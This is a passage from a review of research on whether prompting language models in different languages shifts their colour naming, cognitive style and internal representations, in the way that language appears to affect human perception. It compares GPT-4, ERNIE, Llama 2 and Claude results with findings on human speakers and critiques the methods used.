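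Zhao also found that sonorants, which include the nasals *m* and *n* as well as *l* and *r*, sound more pleasant than other consonants. This fits poorly with the finding that Dutch speakers hear words that start with a nasal as negative, although pleasantness and valence are not quite the same and Zhao didn't test Dutch speakers. The choices of any two language groups were strongly correlated across the letter contrasts (r = 0.79 to 0.89). If people's intuitions about sounds differ so little between languages, a model that gave nearly the same answers in English and Mandarin would be closer to human listeners than one whose answers reversed.

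## Colour-naming tests

Languages differ much more clearly in their colour words than their speakers do in their intuitions about sounds. English speakers call both a clear sky and a navy uniform blue, while Russian speakers must choose between *goluboy* (light blue) and *siniy* (dark blue). Vietnamese has one word, *xanh*, for both green and blue. *Colour in Translation*, by Mylonas, Ahmed and colleagues, gives the example of Himba, a language of Namibia, in which *serandu* covers red and pink. Researchers can show the same colours to speakers of any language, and for decades they have used much the same set of 330 chips from the Munsell colour system. Colour has therefore become the standard test of whether language affects perception.

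### Naming colours and telling them apart

Knowing two words for blue doesn't necessarily make a person better at telling two blues apart. *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues, 2007) tested how well Russian and English speakers in the Boston area could tell blues apart. Participants saw a blue square above two others, one of which was identical to it, and pressed a key to pick the match as quickly as they could. The non-matching square was sometimes on the other side of the participant's own border between light and dark blue and sometimes on the same side. The table gives average response times in milliseconds for the most similar shades.

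| Second task | Russian, across border | Russian, same side | English, across border | English, same side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 900 | 914 |
| Remember a grid pattern | 1,162 | 1,270 | 911 | 922 |
| Remember a number | 1,325 | 1,260 | 952 | 955 |

With no second task, Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster when the two shades had different Russian names than when they shared one. English speakers showed no significant difference. Silently rehearsing an eight-digit number, which occupies inner speech, removed the Russian advantage, but remembering a pattern did not. Winawer and colleagues concluded that Russian speakers draw on words while they compare colours, and that their vision has not changed permanently. A language model could conceivably show a similar effect. A prompt doesn't retrain the model, so its language could affect an answer only while the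 model is working it out.

All the participants received their instructions in English, so the experiment compared native languages, not languages of instruction. PsyPost's *Bilinguals perceive shades differently based on which language they are using* describes experiments that are closer to changing the language of a prompt. People who spoke both Lithuanian and Norwegian did a colour discrimination task twice, once in each language. Lithuanian has separate words for light blue (*žydra*) and dark blue (*mėlyna*), while Norwegian has only *blå*. When working in Lithuanian, the participants distinguished two blues faster if the shades had different Lithuanian names. This advantage disappeared when they worked in Norwegian.

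Other studies have not found the effect. *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* (Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes, 2020) repeated the Russian experiment with more trials per colour pair. Russian speakers were faster across the border between light blue and green, but not across the one between the two blues. Martinovic and colleagues note that dark blues are harder to tell apart and that the Russian speakers in the original study were slower overall, which could have inflated their times for pairs on the same side. *Linguistic encoding and blue shade discrimination* (Vanek, Hilton and colleagues) tested 3,912 people with 80 native languages. Speakers of the 16 languages with two words for blue were not significantly faster or more accurate. *Categorical color perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison of visual search* (Wakui, 2025) did find effects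 at language-specific borders, which Wakui suggests depend on the task.

The human pattern that a model is supposed to reproduce is therefore disputed. However, most tests of models have used naming, and the differences in naming are well accepted.

### GPT-4 in English and Russian

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023 preprint, journal version 2024) reports the first such test, which compared GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now long out of date. The prompts were entirely in English or entirely in Russian. GPT-4 first listed 15 basic colour names in each language. The models then received each of the 330 chips as a hex code, the format web pages use for colours (#FF0000 is pure red), and chose the best name from the list. They did this ten times per chip, with the list in a new order each time. For comparison,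 103 British and 51 Russian participants chose from the same lists while looking at coloured squares.

A colour map gives each of the 330 chips its most frequent name, and the adjusted Rand index measures how well two maps agree. Across all 54,285 pairs of chips, it counts how often the maps agree on whether the two chips share a name, then corrects for chance. A score of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means identical groupings. The index ignores the names themselves, so it can also compare a Russian map with an English one.

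| Model | Agreement with English speakers | Agreement with Russian speakers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The British participants' map agreed much better with maps from an earlier laboratory study of English speakers, at 0.73 to 0.75. One of GPT-4's failures was overusing turquoise, which was its most frequent name for 46 chips but people's most frequent name for only 15.

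In Russian, GPT-4 did separate light from dark shades of both blue and purple. These are the numbers of chips for each name:

| Russian name | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| *siniy* (dark blue) | 18 | 29 |
| *goluboy* (light blue) | 33 | 26 |
| *fioletovyy* (violet) | 27 | 32 |
| *lilovyy* (lilac) | 20 | 18 |

GPT-4 called 51 chips blue, a similar number to the Russian speakers' 55. However, it classed only 35% of its blue chips as dark blue, compared with 53% for the Russian speakers.

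Marjieh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 replicates differences between the languages. However, part of the difference was built into the task, because the Russian and English prompts offered different lists of colour names. A model that must choose between *siniy* and *goluboy* will divide the blues somewhere. Giving the Russian list with English instructions would show whether the language of the instructions has an effect of its own. The hex codes are also a problem, because web pages and programming guides often print them next to colour names, so GPT-4 could have learned many of the pairs as text. This might explain some of GPT-4's use of turquoise, which is a standard colour name on the web.

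### People and GPT-4 in 22 languages

An overlapping team then let people and models choose their own colour words. For *Studying the Effect of Globalization on Color Perception*, Niedermann, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,280 speakers of 22 languages online and asked each to name 50 of the chips with a single everyday word. GPT-4 received the same request 50 times per chip in each language, again with hex codes. Its system prompt was always in English and told it to follow the user's instructions and reply in the user's language, so the prompts were bilingual except when the user's message was also in English. The team didn't test translated system prompts, so the results don't show whether the English instructions made a difference.

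GPT-4 used different colour vocabularies in different languages, but almost always a larger one than people did. The paper prints four pairs of maps:

| Language | Names on people's map | Names on GPT-4's map |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 10 | 11 |
| German | 13 | 18 |
| Korean | 16 | 24 |
| Arabic | 18 | 21 |

The Vietnamese maps are very similar, with *xanh* covering 148 chips for people and 140 for GPT-4. In German, GPT-4's most common name was *türkis*, for 55 chips, but this word doesn't appear on the German speakers' map. The turquoise problem therefore also occurred outside English and without a fixed list of names. GPT-4 generally preferred rarer words, such as "burgundy" and "mint" in English. Niedermann and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 learned mainly from written text and lacks a sense of which words people use in everyday conversation.

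GPT-4 tended to use more colour names in the languages in which people did (r = 0.39), but with 25 groups of participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant. The vocabularies of people and GPT-4 overlapped by 59% on average. Spelling affects both figures. For instance, the Japanese speakers' map counts *midori* (green) as two colours, with 47 chips under its phonetic spelling and 29 under a spelling that uses a Chinese character.

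Niedermann and colleagues report the adjusted Rand index between pairs of human maps, but not between GPT-4's maps and people's. English speakers' maps agreed with those of Dutch speakers at 0.70, Italian speakers at 0.59, Russian speakers at 0.55 and Japanese speakers at 0.42. In Marjieh and colleagues' study, GPT-4 prompted in Russian agreed with Russian speakers at 0.54, about as well as English speakers did here. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but an index of 0.54 is not evidence that GPT-4 divides colours in a specifically Russian way. Marjieh and colleagues could check this with their existing data by comparing GPT-4's English map with the Russian speakers' map. If that agreement is also about 0.54, prompting in Russian brought GPT-4's map no closer to theirs overall.

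### Models that see the colours

Models that accept images can name a colour from a picture instead of a code. Niedermann and colleagues also showed the chips to a version of GPT-4 with vision, which again used more names than people did. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) showed six small open models, including Qwen2.5 and InternVL3, plain squares in 957 colours and asked what they would call each one. They translated the whole prompt into nine other languages and counted the colour names that all the models used in each language.

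| Language | Names used by all models |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 22 |
| English | 21 |
| Spanish | 13 |
| German | 9 |
| Russian | 8 |
| Italian, Portuguese | 7 each |
| French, Japanese, Korean | 6 each |

Spanish had about twice as many shared names as Italian, Portuguese or French. These related languages should have given similar results if the models had absorbed how speakers of each language divide colours. Gomez-Villa and colleagues therefore attribute the differences to training data rather than language family, though they didn't measure that data. Their explanation is plausible because five of the six models come from Chinese developers, whose models learn mostly from Chinese and English text.

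The counts are also a poor measure of vocabulary. A name counts only if every model uses it, so the weakest model in each language limits the count, as Gomez-Villa and colleagues acknowledge. The six names on the French list don't include *vert* (green), even though green was the colour the models mentioned most often in French. A model is very unlikely to have called none of the 957 colours *vert*. One model may have replied in another language, or the program may have failed to match its answers because of capital letters or punctuation. Counting each model's names separately, after checking the language of its replies, would give a better comparison.

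The study also found that names for the same colour varied with the size of the language model and the object shown. The team compared versions of InternVL that processed images identically but had language models of different sizes. The smallest version used one of the 21 common English names in 73% of its answers, a larger one in 60% and the largest in 79%. InternVL3 added words like "light" or "dark" in about 54% of its answers about sofas and 6% of those about cubes, although both appeared in the same colours.

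### From colour words to colour discrimination

Correctly naming colour chips *goluboy* and *siniy* shows a knowledge of Russian vocabulary, which a competent translator would have regardless of native language. It does not show a change in discrimination, meaning that the model tells the two blues apart more accurately when prompted in Russian. No test of this seems to have appeared. *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias* (2025) tested newer models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, but its naming experiment was in English.

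Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of colours are. Its ratings correlated strongly with people's (r = 0.89), but the researchers ran this task only in English. Repeating it in Russian would be easy, but a difference between the Russian and English ratings would be ambiguous. Winawer and colleagues cite the objection that people may rate two colours as more similar because the colours share a name, and a model could do the same.

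Two studies from 2026 involve colour words in several languages but don't test the ability to tell colours apart. In *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) showed a small LLaVA model two coloured objects. They gave it a text that assigned an item to each object by colour, then asked which item belonged to an object identified by shape, such as the cone. They tested every combination of English, French, Mandarin and Arabic for the text and the question. Accuracy averaged 98.8% when the two languages matched and 94.7% when they differed, and was lowest, at 90%, for a Mandarin text and an Arabic question. The objects had plainly different colours, such as red and blue, so the errors probably came from failures to connect the text with the question.

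In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) compared how six models represent colour descriptions internally. They scored how closely the arrangement of the descriptions matched between languages, with 1 as a perfect match, and found scores of 0.15 to 0.7, depending on the layer. The match between these arrangements and how the colours look to people scored only 0 to 0.2. The models seem to organise colour descriptions in partly similar ways across languages without closely following how the colours look.

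Learning colour words can change how a network represents colours. In *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*, Tomasello, Shaman and colleagues (2026) trained networks that simulate parts of the brain, teaching each either one label for two shades of blue or a separate label for each shade. With separate labels, the two shades produced more distinct activity. Each network learned only one system of names, whereas a multilingual model has learned several, so the question is whether the language of the prompt determines which one affects its judgements.

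A direct test could show a model Winawer and colleagues' squares as images. Hex codes wouldn't work, because the model could find the match by comparing the characters. Response times mean little for a model, so the shades would have to be similar enough to cause errors. The test would measure how much accuracy rises when the shades fall on opposite sides of the border between the two Russian blues, then subtract the rise with English prompts from the rise with Russian ones. With 1,000 trials in each of the four conditions and accuracy of about 75%, the difference would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The border between light blue and green would serve as a control, since those colours have different names in both languages. If Russian prompts changed the names the model gave but not its accuracy, it would resemble the Russian speakers in Martinovic and colleagues' study,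 who were no faster at telling the blues apart despite having two words for them.

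## Tests of attention to objects and context

Each question in the colour tests is about a single colour. Most scenes contain many things, so describing them also depends on what the speaker notices or considers worth mentioning. Psychologists have found that what people notice and mention differs on average between countries, and several teams have tested whether changing a prompt's language changes a model's answers in the same way.

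### How people describe scenes and pair words

Masuda, Batdorj and Senzaki (2020), in *Culture and Attention*, distinguish analytic thinking, which focuses on single objects and their features, from holistic thinking, which considers objects together with their surroundings. On average, North Americans think more analytically and East Asians more holistically. When Japanese and American participants described animated underwater scenes, the Japanese tended to describe the whole scene and the Americans tended to focus on the main object. *Does Language Matter?* summarises eye-tracking research in which North Americans looked more at the main objects in pictures than Chinese participants did.

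The contrast also appears when people pair words. Given seagull, sky and dog, someone who pairs the seagull with the dog is choosing by category, since both are animals, while someone who pairs the seagull with the sky is choosing by relation, since seagulls fly in the sky. The usual score is the number of relational pairs minus the number of categorical ones, so seven relational and three categorical choices give a score of 4.

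Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004), in *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, used ten triads to separate the effect of language from that of culture. They tested Chinese university students who also knew English, each in one of the two languages. These are the average scores:

| Students | Tested in Chinese | Tested in English |
|---|---|---|
| From mainland China, tested in the US | 4.64 | −0.73 |
| From mainland China, tested in Beijing | 3.24 | 1.63 |
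| From Hong Kong, tested in the US | 1.31 | 0.50 |
| From Singapore, tested in the US | 1.38 | −0.38 |

European American students, tested in English, clearly preferred to pair by category. Students from mainland China paired more by relation in Chinese than in English, but the language made no significant difference to those from Hong Kong and Singapore. Ji and colleagues then tested students in Beijing and Hong Kong in both languages, about two weeks apart, and again found a language effect only in Beijing. They think this is because people in Hong Kong and Singapore learn English early and use both languages in the same surroundings. If so, the language may bring to mind the setting in which a person usually speaks it, and the effect doesn't come from Chinese grammar.

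It is therefore unclear which bilinguals a model should resemble. A multilingual model learns both languages in the same training run, which seems closer to the Hong Kong case, where language had no effect.

The averages also leave out a lot of variation. According to *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, holistic thinking is more common in the rice-farming areas of China than in the wheat-farming ones. *Thinking and Intelligence* mentions later research that found no overall difference in categorisation between Western and East Asian participants.

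### The case for a switch between English and Chinese

The best-known evidence that models change their thinking style with the prompt's language comes from an experiment by Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. As Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, describes it, they gave GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, the same psychological tests in English and in Chinese, 100 times in each language. Three of the seven tasks measured thinking style:

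- In the attribution task, the models read about someone's behaviour and rated how far personality and circumstances had caused it. In Chinese, they put more weight on circumstances.
- In the logic task, they judged arguments such as "all things made of plants are healthy, cigarettes are made of plants, so cigarettes are healthy". The conclusion follows from the premises but is absurd. In Chinese, the models were more likely to reject it.
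- In the change task, they estimated the probability of events such as two fighting kindergarteners becoming lovers as adults. The estimates were higher in Chinese.

The other four tasks measured how strongly the models put the group before the individual. In one, the models chose a pair of circles to represent a person's relationship with family or colleagues, and the circles they chose overlapped more when the prompt was in Chinese. The language also affected practical advice. In an example from MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, GPT favoured an insurance slogan about "your future" in English and one about "your family's future" in Chinese.

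Both models shifted in the same direction. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) adds that the results held for different prompt formats. Lu and Zhang told Dolan that the effects were medium to large by the standards of behavioural science. This kind of effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers, and by convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In a study of people, the spread reflects differences between individuals, but here it reflects only how much one model's answers vary from run to run, which is usually much less. A small shift in a model's ratings can therefore count as a large effect.

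Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, report that Lu and colleagues used temperature 0, which would reduce the spread further. They also report that the tests included only 12 attribution stories, four logic problems and four change questions. Asking four questions 100 times each gives a precise result for those four but little evidence of how the models would answer others.

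An English prompt that began "You are an average person born and living in China" produced answers much like those to the Chinese prompts. The persona had a stronger effect here than in most of the value questionnaires, where naming a country and changing the language often had different results. The similarity suggests that the Chinese prompts cued a Chinese point of view, which a short English sentence could do just as well.

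### Eight tasks with two sets of models

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, tested more kinds of task. They prompted American and Chinese models in both English and Chinese, and ran every task 100 times in each of the four conditions. GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 handled text and described pictures, while OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Baidu's iRAG-1.0 drew pictures. Four of the eight tasks concerned thinking style, and the table gives the results for those four, averaged over the American and Chinese models.

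| Task and measure | Chinese prompt | English prompt | Direction expected from people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a landscape: additional objects | 10.71 | 8.91 | Yes |
| Draw a landscape: height of the horizon in pixels | 523 | 530 | No significant difference |
| Describe a scene: background objects | 10.06 | 10.90 | No, the opposite |
| Explain behaviour: individual causes (1 to 7) | 4.68 | 4.74 | Yes |
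| Explain behaviour: collective causes (1 to 7) | 3.05 | 2.93 | Yes |
| Pair items: relational minus categorical | 7.10 | 7.04 | No significant difference |

Horizon height is a measure from research on children's drawings, where a higher horizon leaves more room for the ground and the things on it. In the data that Masuda and colleagues compared, the horizon averaged 35% of the picture's height for Canadian pupils, 53% for Japanese pupils and 58% for Mongolian pupils. In the 1,024-pixel-high pictures from DALL-E 3 and iRAG-1.0, it averaged 51% with Chinese prompts and 52% with English ones, both close to the Japanese figure.

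The shift in explanations of behaviour is in the expected direction but very small. For collective causes, it is 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, which gives an effect size of 0.34 because the runs differed so little from one another.

Even that shift may come from the wording. The English story is about a coworker called "Z" who "consistently" showed up late. In the Chinese version, the coworker has an ordinary familiar name, Xiao Li, and is "often" late for meetings. Someone who is consistently late seems more personally to blame than someone who is often late. The test used only one story, so its translation could affect the whole result.

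The average pairing scores, 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English, are misleading because they combine two large shifts in opposite directions. Hu and colleagues report that ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English. GPT-4o must therefore have scored 8.90 in Chinese (2 × 7.10 − 5.30) and 7.30 in English (2 × 7.04 − 6.78). These two scores average 8.10, which matches the published mean for GPT-4o.

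| | Chinese prompt | English prompt | Change when switching to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 5.30 | 6.78 | −1.48 |
| GPT-4o | 8.90 | 7.30 | +1.60 |

In Chinese, GPT-4o moved 1.60 points towards relational pairing, while ERNIE moved 1.48 points away from it. The main effect of language is therefore only 0.06 points, but the interaction between language and model is 3.08. Hu and colleagues call ERNIE's result a "cultural reversal" and don't discuss GPT-4o's shift, although it is slightly larger and in the same direction as the mainland students' shift. They also conclude that the relationships between the items are probably stable whatever the input language, but neither model's scores support this.

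Both models preferred relational pairs in both languages. *Exploring the Frontiers of LLMs in Psychological Applications* (2024) mentions a 2023 study with a similar result, in which language models consistently favoured holistic thinking. If the scores here are out of ten, as in the original experiment, GPT-4o was more relational in English than any of the Chinese student groups were in Chinese. The phrase "most closely related" in the prompt may have raised the scores. Asking which two items are "most alike" would probably lower them, and might also change the difference between the languages.

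### Long answers, separate systems and automatic scoring

The models mentioned more background objects when describing scenes in English, which seems to contradict the human findings. Longer descriptions could explain this, since they have room for more objects of every kind. Hu and colleagues suggest that English prompts lead to wordier answers, but they don't report how long the descriptions were.

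In a hypothetical example, an English description makes 11 references to the background and 11 to the main fish, while a shorter Chinese one makes 10 and 5. The English description has more background references, but they make up half of its total, compared with two thirds in the Chinese one. Measured by share, the Chinese description focuses more on context. Hu and colleagues could calculate this share from the 200 descriptions they already have in each language. In a new experiment, they could also ask the models to name exactly ten things in the scene, then count how many belong to the background.

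Answers to another task make wordiness a more plausible explanation. When the models described their "ideal state", they used more words for excited feelings in English than in Chinese (1.50 against 0.44) and more words for calm ones (2.83 against 1.90). Americans are supposed to prefer excitement and East Asians calm, so a cultural shift should have made the English answers mention excitement more and calm less. Longer answers would mention both more. But length can't explain everything, because English prompts also raised the models' ratings of both kinds of feeling on a fixed scale.

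The landscapes contained more objects when the prompt was in Chinese, and wordiness doesn't explain that. DALL-E 3 drew the American pictures and GPT-4o wrote the American descriptions, so the difference between drawing and describing was not a lack of coherence within the same model, although Hu and colleagues describe it that way. Testing a model that can do both would allow a proper comparison. The number of objects also varied about twice as much with Chinese prompts (a standard deviation of 4.70 against 2.26). Without a breakdown by system, it's possible that only one of the two systems added objects.

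Scoring is another weak point. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Max counted the objects in the pictures, and DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted those in the descriptions. Using an American and a Chinese model for each was sensible, but Hu and colleagues also matched the language of the scoring instructions to the language of the prompt. If a scorer counts more objects in the same picture when instructed in Chinese, pictures from Chinese prompts will seem to contain more objects even if they don't. Scoring every picture with both sets of instructions would reveal this. So would having people count the objects in a sample, which the team acknowledges it didn't do.

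### Where the results conflict

The two experiments overlap less than their conclusions suggest. Sun and Wang tried to replicate the work of Lu and colleagues with eight newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and ERNIE 4.5, and covered more of the original tasks. The table shows the effect of switching to Chinese in each study.

| Task | Lu, Song and Zhang | Sun and Wang | Hu and colleagues |
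|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining behaviour | More weight on circumstances | No overall change | Small shift in the same direction |
| Judging logical arguments | More reliance on intuition | No overall change | Not tested |
| Expecting change | Higher estimates | No overall change | Not tested |
| Choosing overlapping circles | More overlap | Only ERNIE changed | Not tested |
| Pairing items | Not tested | Not tested | Opposite shifts in the two models |
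| Describing a scene | Not tested | Not tested | Fewer background objects |
| Drawing a landscape | Not tested | Not tested | More objects |

Lu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both tested how models explain behaviour. Their average results point in the same direction, but they differ on the American model. Lu and colleagues found the shift in both GPT-4 and ERNIE. In the later study, Hu and colleagues found that ERNIE rated individual causes lower in Chinese, but GPT-4o's ratings didn't change significantly. The two studies tested different versions of the models, and the later one used one story instead of twelve, so the difference could reflect a real change between versions or just the choice of story.

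They also disagree about how far the findings generalise. Lu and colleagues conclude that Chinese prompts bring out a more holistic style. GPT-4o's pairing fits that conclusion well, but ERNIE paired fewer items by relation in Chinese, so the conclusion doesn't hold for every task. Hu and colleagues argue that models have an unstable "machine culture" of their own, but one reversal, one count that depends on answer length, and pictures from separate systems are weak evidence for such a broad idea. Their data do show that the effect of language depends on the model and the task.

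In Sun and Wang's replication, the overall effect of language was close to zero in all four main experiments. For expected change, the average difference was 0.004 points on a seven-point scale, but individual models shifted in opposite directions. GPT-4.1 rated change 0.23 points more likely in Chinese, as Lu and colleagues would predict, while Kimi K2 rated it 0.30 points less likely.

But their instructions may have suppressed an effect. In the attribution experiment, they told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar sentence made English answers resemble Chinese ones, so this instruction may have removed most of the difference between the languages. The sample instructions also tell the models to assume nothing about cultural background and to choose the neutral rating when a story lacks detail. The models also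 had to give reasons for every answer, which the original experiment didn't require.

Sun and Wang say they wrote new questions because Lu and colleagues had not released theirs. Their results are good evidence that the effect isn't robust, but they don't show that the original result was wrong for the original models. Running the original questions on current models, with and without the extra instructions, would show whether the models or the instructions made the difference.

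None of these studies tested people in both languages on its own questions. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) did, but on a different task, interpreting words like "this" and "that", whose meaning depends on where the speaker is. Chinese speakers switched easily between their own viewpoint and someone else's, while English speakers were less consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored similarly in the two languages, with 64%, 58%, 40% and 38% in four conditions in English and 68%, 62%, 40% and 44% in Chinese. The paper suggests that models may interpret these words in an English way even when they answer in Chinese. Models may also be poor at taking another person's viewpoint, since they did worse on those questions in both languages.

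### Japanese and English captions

*Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (Sabir, Gasper and colleagues, 2025) used the order of mention rather than the number of objects, because counting objects favours long descriptions. Models described photographs in English or Japanese, and GPT-4o classified each description as holistic if it began with the background and analytic if it began with an object. For example, a description of a motorcycle parked near a beach is analytic if it starts with the motorcycle and holistic if it starts with the sand and palm trees.

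Some comparisons are between different models, such as Google's Gemma 3 12B writing in English and VILA-JP, a model built for Japanese, writing in Japanese. On 5,000 photographs, 13.78% of Gemma's descriptions and 16.90% of VILA-JP's began with the background. The models differ in developer, size and training images as well as main language, and any of these could cause the gap. Even if Japanese training text were the cause, the comparison would show only the effect of training, not the effect of a user switching from English to Japanese, which leaves the model's training unchanged. To test the effect of switching, researchers have to prompt one model in both languages, while isolating the effect of training would require two models that differ only in the language of their training data.

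Sabir and colleagues report results for individual models in both languages. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that began with the background. To classify the descriptions, GPT-4o received either five randomly chosen examples or six split evenly between the two types.

| Model | Examples given to the scorer | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Five random | 19.22 | 23.64 |
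| GPT-4o | Six balanced | 19.80 | 28.64 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Five random | 14.50 | 13.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Six balanced | 13.54 | 21.14 |

When the scorer gets different examples, GPT-4o's gap between the languages grows from 4.4 to 8.8 points, and Gemma's changes from −1.0 to 7.6. Three native Japanese speakers also classified 200 of GPT-4o's Japanese descriptions and called 17.75% of them holistic, compared with 29.00% for the automatic scorer. The speakers' figure is below GPT-4o's percentage for English in the table, although the photographs were different and nobody checked the English descriptions in the same way. The gap might be much smaller, or absent, if people scored both languages.

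Grammar is another explanation. "A cat on a sofa" becomes *sofa no ue no neko* in Japanese, with the sofa first and the cat last. A faithful translation can therefore turn an analytic description into a holistic one. Sabir and colleagues tested this with captions written by people:

| Captions | Holistic |
|---|---|
| English originals | 12.34% |
| The same, translated into Japanese | 27.54% |
| The same, translated back into English | 15.20% |

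Translation alone raised the figure by 15.2 points, without anyone looking at the pictures again. GPT-4o's English and Japanese descriptions of the 5,000 photographs differed by at most 8.8 points, so word order could account for all of this difference. Sabir and colleagues acknowledge that the structure of the output language matters, but still attribute the results partly to a cultural way of seeing.

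They also found that GPT-4o's Spanish descriptions began with the background about as often as its English ones (19.12%). This fits either explanation, because the researchers treat Spanish speakers as Westerners and Spanish also puts the cat before the sofa. Thai would be a better test because its word order in such phrases resembles that of English, while people in Thailand, like those in China, choose more relational pairs than Americans do. If GPT-4o began with the background as often in Thai as in Japanese, word order couldn't be the reason.

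GPT-4o began its descriptions with the background more often when the photographs were taken in Japan. With 1,000 such photographs, 57.60% of its English descriptions and 73.37% of its Japanese ones began this way. The gap between the languages was also wider, at 15.8 points, slightly more than translation alone had produced. Sabir and colleagues attribute the higher percentages to the cultural content of the pictures. But they had filtered the first set to keep photographs with clearly detectable objects, and had picked the Japanese set by hand so that the background dominated half of the scenes. A model that began with the most prominent thing in each picture would show a similar rise.

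A model trained on Japanese captions may not learn what Japanese speakers tend to mention. Buettner, Emmerson and Kovashka (2025), in *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity*, point out that developers often produce such captions by machine-translating English ones, so an English speaker chose what to describe. In one of their examples, Japanese speakers mention a blue sky that the English caption leaves out. The researchers had a model rewrite English captions before translation, using captions by native speakers as a guide. Training with several kinds of rewritten caption made another model up to 3.5 points better at matching pictures with captions by German and Japanese speakers. This suggests that ordinary translated captions lack some of what those speakers would say, and prompting a model in Japanese can't bring out habits that were absent from its training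 data.

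## Measurements inside the model

The earlier experiments looked at outputs such as captions, colour names and advice. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also examine the computation between the prompt and the answer, and alter it to see whether the answer changes.

According to the most common account, a multilingual model uses its layers in three stages:

1. The early layers combine fragments into words and register the language of the text.
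2. The middle layers work out the content of the answer, using concepts that are largely the same in every language.
3. The late layers turn that content into words of the reply language.

Even if this account is right and a model shares concepts across languages, the language of a conversation can still change the advice the model gives and the values it expresses. Hu and colleagues cite the account as evidence against the idea that each language brings out a different "cultural mind" in a model.

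### English words in the middle layers

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 2, a model trained on text that was 89.7% English. A model normally converts only the hidden state from its last layer into probabilities for the next token. The paper applied the same conversion to earlier layers, a method called the logit lens, which shows roughly what token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

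In one task, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then gave *fleur* (flower) without a translation. The prompt contained no English, but the middle layers favoured the English word "flower" before the last layer produced the correct Chinese word, 花. In the largest version of Llama 2, no word stood out in layers 1 to 40, the English word dominated in layers 41 to 70, and the Chinese word dominated in the last ten.

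This doesn't mean that Llama 2 translates everything into English first, because the logit lens misses much of the hidden state in the middle layers, which has no direct effect on the choice of the next token. Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers represent concepts, and that these lie closer to English words than to others because the training text was mostly English. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) supports the link to training text. It reports that LLM-jp, a model trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese, went through mostly Japanese words when it worked in Japanese. Japanese words were also more prominent than English ones when it wrote Chinese, but less prominent when it wrote French.

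In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) tested the lean towards English. They calculated how a topic such as animals changes a model's hidden states, then added that change while the model was writing in various languages. Changes calculated from English text worked better than those from other languages, including the one the model was writing in. If the concepts were completely independent of language, it shouldn't matter which language the change was calculated from.

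### One question in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku produced individual answers. They broke the model's hidden states down into features, patterns of activity that each respond to something recognisable, such as an opening quotation mark in French text. They then estimated how strongly the features influenced one another and the answer.

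In one example, the model had to complete a sentence giving the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. In all three languages, features for small size became active on the word for "small" and, together with features for opposites, activated features for "large". Other features detected the language of the sentence and made words from that language more likely, so the model produced a word for "large" in the right language.

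Lindsey and colleagues could change each part separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in French and Chinese as well as English. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The synonym experiment worked only when the new features were several times stronger than normal, so the traced features are probably only part of the mechanism.

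Lindsey and colleagues nevertheless describe English as the default output. The shared features for "large" raised the probability of English words directly, while words in other languages depended more on language-specific features.

They also compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. The share of features active in both versions was highest in the middle layers and low in the first and last layers. This share was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) found a similar structure in models trained on different mixtures of languages, with nearly identical representations across languages and language-specific processing in the later layers.

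### Where processing differs

*Language over Content* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found much less in common between languages. The researchers gave the small model Gemma 2 2B unfinished statements about everyday culture, such as "The most famous football player in the UK is", and mapped the links between features that led to each answer. They scored the overlap between pairs of maps from 0 to 1. Maps for English and Korean statements about the same country scored only 0.01 to 0.02. Maps for American English statements about different countries scored 0.15 to 0.56, though some pairs in Korean scored only 0.04.

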